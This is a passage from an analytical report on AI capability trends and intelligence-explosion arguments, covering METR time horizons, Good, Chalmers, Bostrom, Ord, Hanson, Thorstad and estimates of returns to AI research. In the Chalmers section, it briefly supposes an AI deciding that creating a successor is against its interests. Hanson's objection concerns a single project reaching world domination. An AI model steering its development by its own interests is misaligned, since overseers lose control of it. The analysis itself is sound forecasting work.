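where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve reaches 0.8, which requires (t/h)^β to equal one quarter. If β is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of only 80 minutes.

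A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Some of the apparent change came from the test itself, as GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 after METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March, METR also found and corrected an error in its curve-fitting.

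METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours of human work, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The January set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. Once an AI succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its success curve falls to 50% is at or beyond that of the longest tasks, so a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. Even Claude Opus 4.5's much shorter estimate of 320 minutes had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

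The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post with published code. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times of those who succeeded suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler did not test for one important bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

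In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and reported without a margin of error, so they are provisional.

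METR's time horizons compare AI with skilled contractors who are new to each task, and whom METR likens to new hires or freelancers, so even a long horizon does not rank an AI against the best engineers. An engineer who had worked on the same software for years might finish a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes. METR also counts only the human attempts that succeeded, so an AI at its 50% horizon fails half the time at tasks that the timed people completed.

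The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly exceed what AI achieves on real work at OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is growing. For example, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 35% of real research tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is a good reason not to read METR's figures as forecasts of what AI can do in an office, though it does not refute them, because they describe a different set of tasks.

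### Domains without a good comparison

These results are strong evidence that AI can outperform nearly everyone on problems with clear rules and checkable answers. They do not establish superiority in "virtually all domains", because the tested domains are not a fair sample of all domains. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America notes that this works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check success, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The domains that are easiest to test are therefore also the ones where companies can train AI most effectively, so average benchmark scores probably overstate how good AI is elsewhere.

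Results from METR's new tasks support this. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The designs have improved, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar" and those of models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's employees are good judges of whether an evaluation would help them, but a few specialists grading one kind of work cannot settle whether AI has good judgement in general.

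Long projects are even harder to compare. Nobody has given an AI and an outstanding person the same company to run for five years, or the same laboratory and budget to see who made the more important discovery. A fair trial would need many pairs of companies or laboratories, because luck affects any single one, and the AI would be obsolete by the time the trial finished.

Bostrom's 1998 definition listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Open mathematical problems test part of the first. Wisdom has no accepted test, and the best evidence on social skills comes from experiments on persuasion, which is only one of them. No good comparison with the best humans exists for:

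- choosing which scientific questions are worth years of work
- running a large organisation
- leading people through a crisis
- negotiating a treaty or settling a long dispute
- raising or teaching a child over many years
- making political and moral judgements on which informed people disagree

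## Arguments and growth models for an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI fast enough and for long enough to far surpass people. Nobody has observed this, and benchmarks only measure what an AI can do on a given date, so the case for it has rested on arguments and simple growth models. These make it plausible that machines could far exceed human ability, but how quickly that would happen depends on assumptions that the arguments do not establish.

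### Good's argument, step by step

Good fitted his argument into two sentences. Written out in full, with one premise that he left unstated (the fourth), it has seven steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
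5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the two premises before it, and step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4. The unstated premise is less secure than it was in 1965, because companies now use AI to help build AI. A machine that designs better than unaided people may not design better than a team of people and slightly weaker machines.

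Good did not fully justify step 6. His definition compares the first machine with people, but the series continues only if the second machine is a better designer than the first. A machine could be more intelligent overall but no better at designing its successor.

The largest gap is between steps 6 and 7. Even if every machine can design a better one, there may be no explosion, because the improvements may shrink or take longer and longer. Suppose the first successor is 10% more intelligent than the original machine, the next is 5% more intelligent than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the improvements together add only about 21%. Or suppose each machine is 10% better than the last but takes twice as long to design. If the first design takes one year, the tenth takes 512 years.

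The mathematician John von Neumann saw a similar problem in the 1940s, when he studied machines that build other machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that he thought machines below a critical level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones, in a process that could become "explosive". He could not say where that level was. By analogy, a machine that surpasses people might still be below the level at which self-improvement sustains itself.

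### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close the gap with an explicit premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis: any gain in intelligence brings at least as large a percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains no longer shrink. At 10% per generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations.

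Chalmers allowed that the premise might hold only for AI systems of a certain type and for a limited number of generations, such as 100. This makes the premise much easier to defend, since 100 successive improvements of 10% would multiply intelligence by almost 14,000. A ceiling on intelligence would prevent superintelligence only if it came early in the series.

Chalmers offered little positive evidence for the premise. He argued that small differences in design ability among people lead to large differences in what they design, and compared Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) makes two sound criticisms of this example. It comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Chalmers also treats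 intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

The premise also does not specify how long a generation takes. Proportionate gains produce exponential growth per generation, but each generation could take a week or a decade. Chalmers added the separate assumption that machines more intelligent than people would run on much faster hardware, so that later generations would take less time than earlier ones.

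Machines able to produce an intelligence explosion might not do so. Chalmers called anything that stops them a "defeater". War or a shortage of energy could be one, but he thought motives were the most likely defeaters. People might prohibit the work, or an AI might decide that creating a more intelligent successor was against its interests. Good did not allow for defeaters when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because he inferred what would happen from what a machine *could* design.

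### Reasons to expect room above the human level

Self-improvement cannot take AI far past people if human intelligence is already near the maximum. Chalmers thought this unlikely, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. Bostrom gave more specific reasons, based on how computers differ from brains. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, lists many of them.

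The simplest difference between computers and brains is speed. Computers can have faster signals as well as faster switches, since light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, and Bostrom considered a millionfold increase in thinking speed physically possible. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Training another human expert takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI almost immediately. Finally, an engineer, or the AI itself, can change one part of its program, test the result and undo the change if it fails, which nobody can do with a brain.

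MIRI calculated that AI scientists a million times faster than people, but no better in any other way, would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis had objected that such differences do not bring great power in nature, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but are not superintelligent by comparison. MIRI replied that the advantages Bostrom describes suggest much larger gaps than that.

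The reply is convincing about how much room there is, but the arithmetic covers only thinking. MIRI acknowledges that some discoveries would also have to wait for equipment such as a particle accelerator. These advantages also don't show how quickly AI systems would find ways to use that room.

### Bostrom's rate equation

In symbols, with *I* for a system's intelligence, *O* for optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) and *R* for recalcitrance, Bostrom's equation for the speed of improvement is

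dI/dt = O/R

The left-hand side is the rate at which intelligence changes over time. The equation is close to a definition, because recalcitrance simply means the amount of effort needed for a given gain. It becomes a forecast only when someone specifies how *O* and *R* change as the system improves:

| Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear: the same amount is added each year |
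| Proportional to I | Constant | Exponential: the same percentage is added each year |
| Constant | Falls as 1/I | Exponential |
| Proportional to I | Falls as 1/I | Hyperbolic: infinite at a fixed date |
| Proportional to I | Rises in proportion to I | Linear |
| Proportional to I | Rises as I² | Slower than linear |

The table shows that self-improvement alone does not guarantee an explosion. In four of the six rows, the system contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, but the results range from growth that keeps slowing to growth that reaches infinity.

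Bostrom's best-known example uses the hyperbolic case. Human effort is constant, and before the AI can help, its intelligence doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to have this effect, recalcitrance must fall as the system improves. The AI then begins to contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. Once it contributes as much as the people do, its intelligence doubles in the next 7.5 months. Just before 18 months have passed since that point, its intelligence has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity. As MIRI points out, Bostrom wrote that the system would approach physical limits first and that his equations were "intended for illustration only".

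Bostrom did, however, expect a moderate or fast takeoff rather than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Given that expectation, his reasons for thinking that recalcitrance would be low matter more than the example.

Thorstad finds these reasons weak. Bostrom compared the 18-month doubling with the combined effect of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, so recalcitrance rose, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending much more on labour and capital. Thorstad also doubts that a machine with twice as many transistors is twice as intelligent.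 From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Bostrom had other reasons, for example that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading everything on the internet or moving to more hardware. In the *Superintelligence 6* discussion of the chapter, readers asked why its developers would not have already used these resources to bring it up to the human level. The later history of language models supports the readers, because developers gave these systems huge amounts of text and hardware long before they approached the human level. An AI could also make each of these gains only once.

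### The power-law model

More recent models combine effort and difficulty into one number. They write

dA/dt = kA^r

where *A* is a measure of the AI's capability, *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* determines how the speed changes as capability rises. Bostrom's examples fit this form. If optimisation power grows as I^a and recalcitrance grows as I^b, then r = a − b.

When r is 1, capability grows exponentially. When r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential, though the amount added each year still rises. When r is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and capability in the model reaches infinity on a definite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

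To see how much depends on r, suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For r = 1, the solution is A = e^t after *t* years. For any other r, it is

A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 4.9 | 30 | 134 | 313 million |

At year 5, the first two columns reach 32 and 148, but the third has no finite value. After one year, the columns are so close that a small measurement error could hide the difference. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict an explosion by fitting a curve to early data.

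The value of r comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make about 1.6 times as much progress. The parameter β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. At β = 0.5, each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers achieve about 71% of the previous percentage growth rate.

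With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers. AI could provide a similar feedback much faster. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent models get this result. They let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software and assume that AI does all the research. The size of the AI workforce is then computing power, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

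dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and if computing power stays constant, r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the extra researchers more than compensate, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling (the r = 1.2 column of the table). If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling, which gives r = 0.8. Finding out which case is closer to reality requires measuring λ and β.

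As Ord notes, this is a model of an efficiency explosion. It shows how a fixed stock of computers could run more and more AI researchers of the same quality, and leaves out the possibility that the researchers become more intelligent. This makes the model conservative in one respect, since more intelligent researchers should make faster progress. But the model therefore does not describe what Good predicted, a series of ever more intelligent machines.

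### Ord's result on generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. But a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and his main result is that the generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Suppose that in the r = 1.2 example, AI improves once a year, and each improvement adds A^1.2 to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, then about 4.3, 10, 26 and, after the fifth year, 76. The continuous version had passed 100,000 six months earlier. The stepped version still grows faster than exponentially, and A reaches about 300,000 after ten years, but it is finite on every date. A stays finite for any fixed generation time, however fast the steps grow, because only a finite number of steps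 fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

For growth to become infinite by some date, the generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, then ten generations take about 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a thousand take 7.5, and the total keeps growing without limit. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years.

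Ord turned this into a theorem. Let *T_n* be the length of round *n* and Δ*A_n* the capability that the round adds. Capability becomes infinite in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum of all the T_n is finite, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
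- The sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite, so the gains eventually exceed every limit.

Both conditions are necessary. If rounds shorten too slowly, as in the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, even enormous improvements in every round do not produce a singularity. If rounds shorten fast enough, the improvements can stay the same size or even get smaller, as long as they still add up to infinity.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of research, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

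2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Chalmers combined this doubling of speed with a 10% gain in intelligence per round, so that both would become infinite after four years. After ten rounds, at just under four years, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent.

The same example shows why Ord considers infinite growth so hard to achieve. The eleventh doubling would have to take about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but improving the training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops cover too little of the process to continue for long by themselves, and that every loop has a minimum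 duration.

If so, he considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress starts at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is temporarily faster than exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit.

Ord's result shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, contrary to a common inference from the power-law model. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would improve about 310-fold in a year, but it would never reach infinity, however long the pattern continued. Both conditions in Ord's result concern the whole future of the process, so a record of a few rounds cannot confirm or rule out a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require AI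 companies to report their generation times.

A measure of AI ability can also reach infinity without the AI being infinitely intelligent. METR's time horizon would become infinite if an AI were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, even if it still learned slowly or lacked creativity. The singularity would then result from how the measure is defined, much as a score that divides by the number of mistakes becomes infinite when someone makes none.

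Hardly anyone in this debate expects capability to become infinite, so the theorem refutes few forecasts. Its practical value is in showing what to measure, including how long each round of improvement takes. Two companies could report the same improvement per model, but their prospects would be very different if one needed a year per round and the other a month.

### Hanson's and Thorstad's objections

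The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008 and returned to it in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a blog post about Bostrom's book. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion.) Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people and might greatly speed up economic growth, but he doubted that one small project could go from weakness to world domination in a few weeks.

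In Hanson's view, intelligence is average performance over many tasks, and both brains and software perform these tasks by combining many specialised parts. Progress comes from many improvements to those parts, made by teams all over the world who sell their improvements to one another. To overtake everyone else, a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and Hanson saw no reason to expect this. The project's competitors can also use better software to develop software faster.

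Hanson's argument is a strong objection to a *local* explosion, but Good's argument does not require a local one. Many companies could go through an explosion together, buying chips from the same suppliers and learning from one another's published research. The leading AI developers are also no longer small projects. Hanson's argument therefore bears mainly on whether one company or country would end up with far more power than the others, and less on how fast AI as a whole would improve.

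Thorstad argues more broadly that the forecast of a long period of accelerating growth is extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and that its supporters have not provided it. A period of rapid growth is not enough evidence, because such periods often end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion.

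Thorstad's first specific objection is that ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds.

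Defenders of the growth models can accept all of this, because β already represents it. Explosive growth in those models requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to compensate as ideas become harder to find. Moore's law is evidence for both sides. Research became 18 times less productive, yet the number of transistors kept doubling because the industry supplied more researchers and money. People could not keep increasing that effort for ever, but AI could in principle supply more of it with every improvement. This reply works only while λ stays above β, and β might not remain constant as AI approaches the best possible design.

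Bottlenecks are a different kind of obstacle. If AI did nine-tenths of the research work instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, progress would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. The power-law model leaves out bottlenecks because it has no step that must wait for something else. An explosion that depended only on better software could happen without new factories, but it would still require experiments to test new designs on a limited number of computers.

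A bottleneck of this size would still allow dramatic change. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would compress a decade of progress by human researchers into each year. Laws, safety research and public debate would have a tenth of the time to respond. Even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion in the strict sense, the world could still face many of the problems associated with one.

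Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have led only to linear gains in performance, a pattern researchers have found in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because a linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, as Ord points out for chess. The choice of scale is as much a problem for people who predict an explosion, because "a thousand times as intelligent" has no clear meaning until they say what they are measuring.

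The remaining objection is that every growth process eventually meets physical limits. The smallest transistors were already only about ten times the width of an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat. Chalmers and Ord agree that growth must stop somewhere, but reply that it may stop far above the human level. That would be enough for superintelligence, which doesn't require infinite growth. In the r = 1.2 example, if a limit halted progress after four years, the AI would still be 3,125 times as capable as when it started.

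Growth would stop at whichever limit comes first. Ord lists several, including the physics of computation, the design of silicon chips, the kind of algorithm AI uses and the data available for training. Limited data could make an AI's abilities very uneven. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics, but many human skills depend on experience that nobody has written down, and an AI could lack the information to learn them however efficient its software became. Such a system might far surpass any mathematician and still fail Bostrom's requirement of superiority in "virtually all domains".

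## Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up its own progress

In Jones's equation, λ measures the gain from extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would accelerate only if λ were greater than β. Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β, called the return to research. To keep percentage growth from slowing, research effort has to double each time the technology doubles if the return is 1, and quadruple if it is 0.5.

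### Returns to research

The simplest way to estimate the return to research is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, assuming both grow at steady percentage rates. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives a return of about 0.27. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compiled these growth rates for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), got 0.32 using a slightly different method. At 0.32, research effort has to grow almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity.

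*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that productivity and research effort rose together so smoothly that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The reanalysis could not even rule out statistically that the research effort Bloom's team measured had no effect on productivity. Anyone who accepts the figure of 0.32 is therefore relying partly on a prior belief that research causes progress, though few people would dispute that belief. It is also difficult to decide whose work to count. Bloom's team gave up on lighting because light became cheaper through research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not add all of it up.

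The data on the chess program Stockfish are better, because its developers keep daily records of their tests and rate each new version. Erdil and colleagues converted the ratings into efficiency, at about 99 Elo points per doubling, and estimated a return of 0.83. Dividing one growth rate by the other would have given 2.4, almost three times as much, because growth was too uneven for the shortcut to work. For four other kinds of software, they had only one long-run figure for progress and used the number of people publishing papers as the measure of effort:

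| Field | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Software seems to have had much higher returns than the economy as a whole, but most of the estimated ranges include 1, the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

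These estimates treat each technology separately, although better chips help people write better software, and better software helps them design better chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out the general condition for acceleration when several technologies help one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in either of two technologies raises its own yearly progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Neither could accelerate alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly progress of each rises by 1.1%, which is more than 1%, so they accelerate together.

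### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) built on that work to estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up even though the number of people, the computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. This can happen without AI doing all the research, and full automation would not guarantee it.

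Their basic model is a loop. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the computing power needed to train a system to a given level. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable on the same computers, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. Let *e* be the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and *c* the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. In Jones's notation, progress accelerates if

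(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

The left-hand side is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It consists of the direct effect of better technology on further discoveries, 1 − β, and the effect that passes through more capable AI. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × e × c > 1

The loop therefore sustains an acceleration if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. A low value for one can cancel out a high value for another. Even if research had high returns, for example, the acceleration would not last if better models barely helped researchers.

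### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They took the first from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given performance falls to about a third each year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled a year, and the ratio is about 1.

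They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them gives a response of about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index and a tripling adds about seven. Using another scale for capability would change *c* and *e* in opposite directions without affecting their product.

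With a return to research of 1, the condition becomes e > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. At that rate, the seven points gained from a tripling of efficiency would triple research effort, which is just enough to maintain the pace of progress now that ideas are harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

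Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence of the figure, so they made a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey Anthropic published with another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9% a point. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. At that value, AI would be speeding up research, but the acceleration could not continue without more people and computers.

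The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the staff's own estimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would mean about 4% a point. Research effort also includes experiments, which take as long as before, so engineers' productivity is only part of it. If staff account for a third of research spending, as one estimate of the cost of training models suggests, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by about 4^(1/3) = 1.6, or 3% a point.

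However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers in that time. If the first eight points made no difference and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, but the increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the models much more useful than before.

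### How much depends on uncertain inputs

The threshold of 15% is itself uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth vary so widely. Keeping the other numbers in the calibration fixed gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
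| 3-fold (the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold (the whole development process) | 2.10 | 7% |

At a tenfold gain, the reported 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If dividing growth rates exaggerated the return as much as it did for Stockfish, the threshold would be around 45%. The calculation helps show what matters, but it is too sensitive to its assumptions to settle whether AI has passed the threshold.

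Spending can also be used to estimate how strongly research effort responds to capability. A company that spends its money well keeps buying AI labour until another dollar would achieve more elsewhere, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI indicates how much the research depends on AI. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of it, which they take from older data as 0.15 to 0.3. For the response to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers if that value is 0.3, and all of it if the value is 0.15. There are no public data on the actual share, but it was probably far below half during most of the period.

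Most of the inputs are guesses by people outside the companies. Headcounts often include sales and office staff, and few companies have disclosed how much computing power they have used for training since 2024. The companies could fill many of these gaps by publishing their spending on staff, experiments and running AI. They could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress, although Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive.

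### Better AI or cheaper AI

Many models assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

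In this model, an explosion requires AI to quickly become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If it only became cheaper to run, the tasks it could not do would hold up the rest. If it only learned to do more tasks, the same computers would be spread across more tasks and do less of each. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion.

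He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, for a return of 1.07. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability. He ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the runs. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the runs, so the cost of running AI may matter more than how many new tasks it can do.

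The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon and makes the strong assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. METR's results for GPT-5 do not fit this assumption, because the model always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and treats AI's ability to choose what to study better than the best researchers only as a gain in efficiency.

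Tadepalli's result is compatible with a present product of 0.56, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI has been helping its developers, while Tadepalli calculated what would eventually happen if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have so far.

### Experiments, scale, data and labour

The elasticities may fall over time if research runs into bottlenecks.

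Experiments could limit how much AI speeds up its own progress, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more researchers can substitute for experimental computing power. They examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which this mix changes when relative prices change by 1%. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for limited computing power, but if it is below 1, limited computing power caps the pace of research however many AI researchers a company runs.

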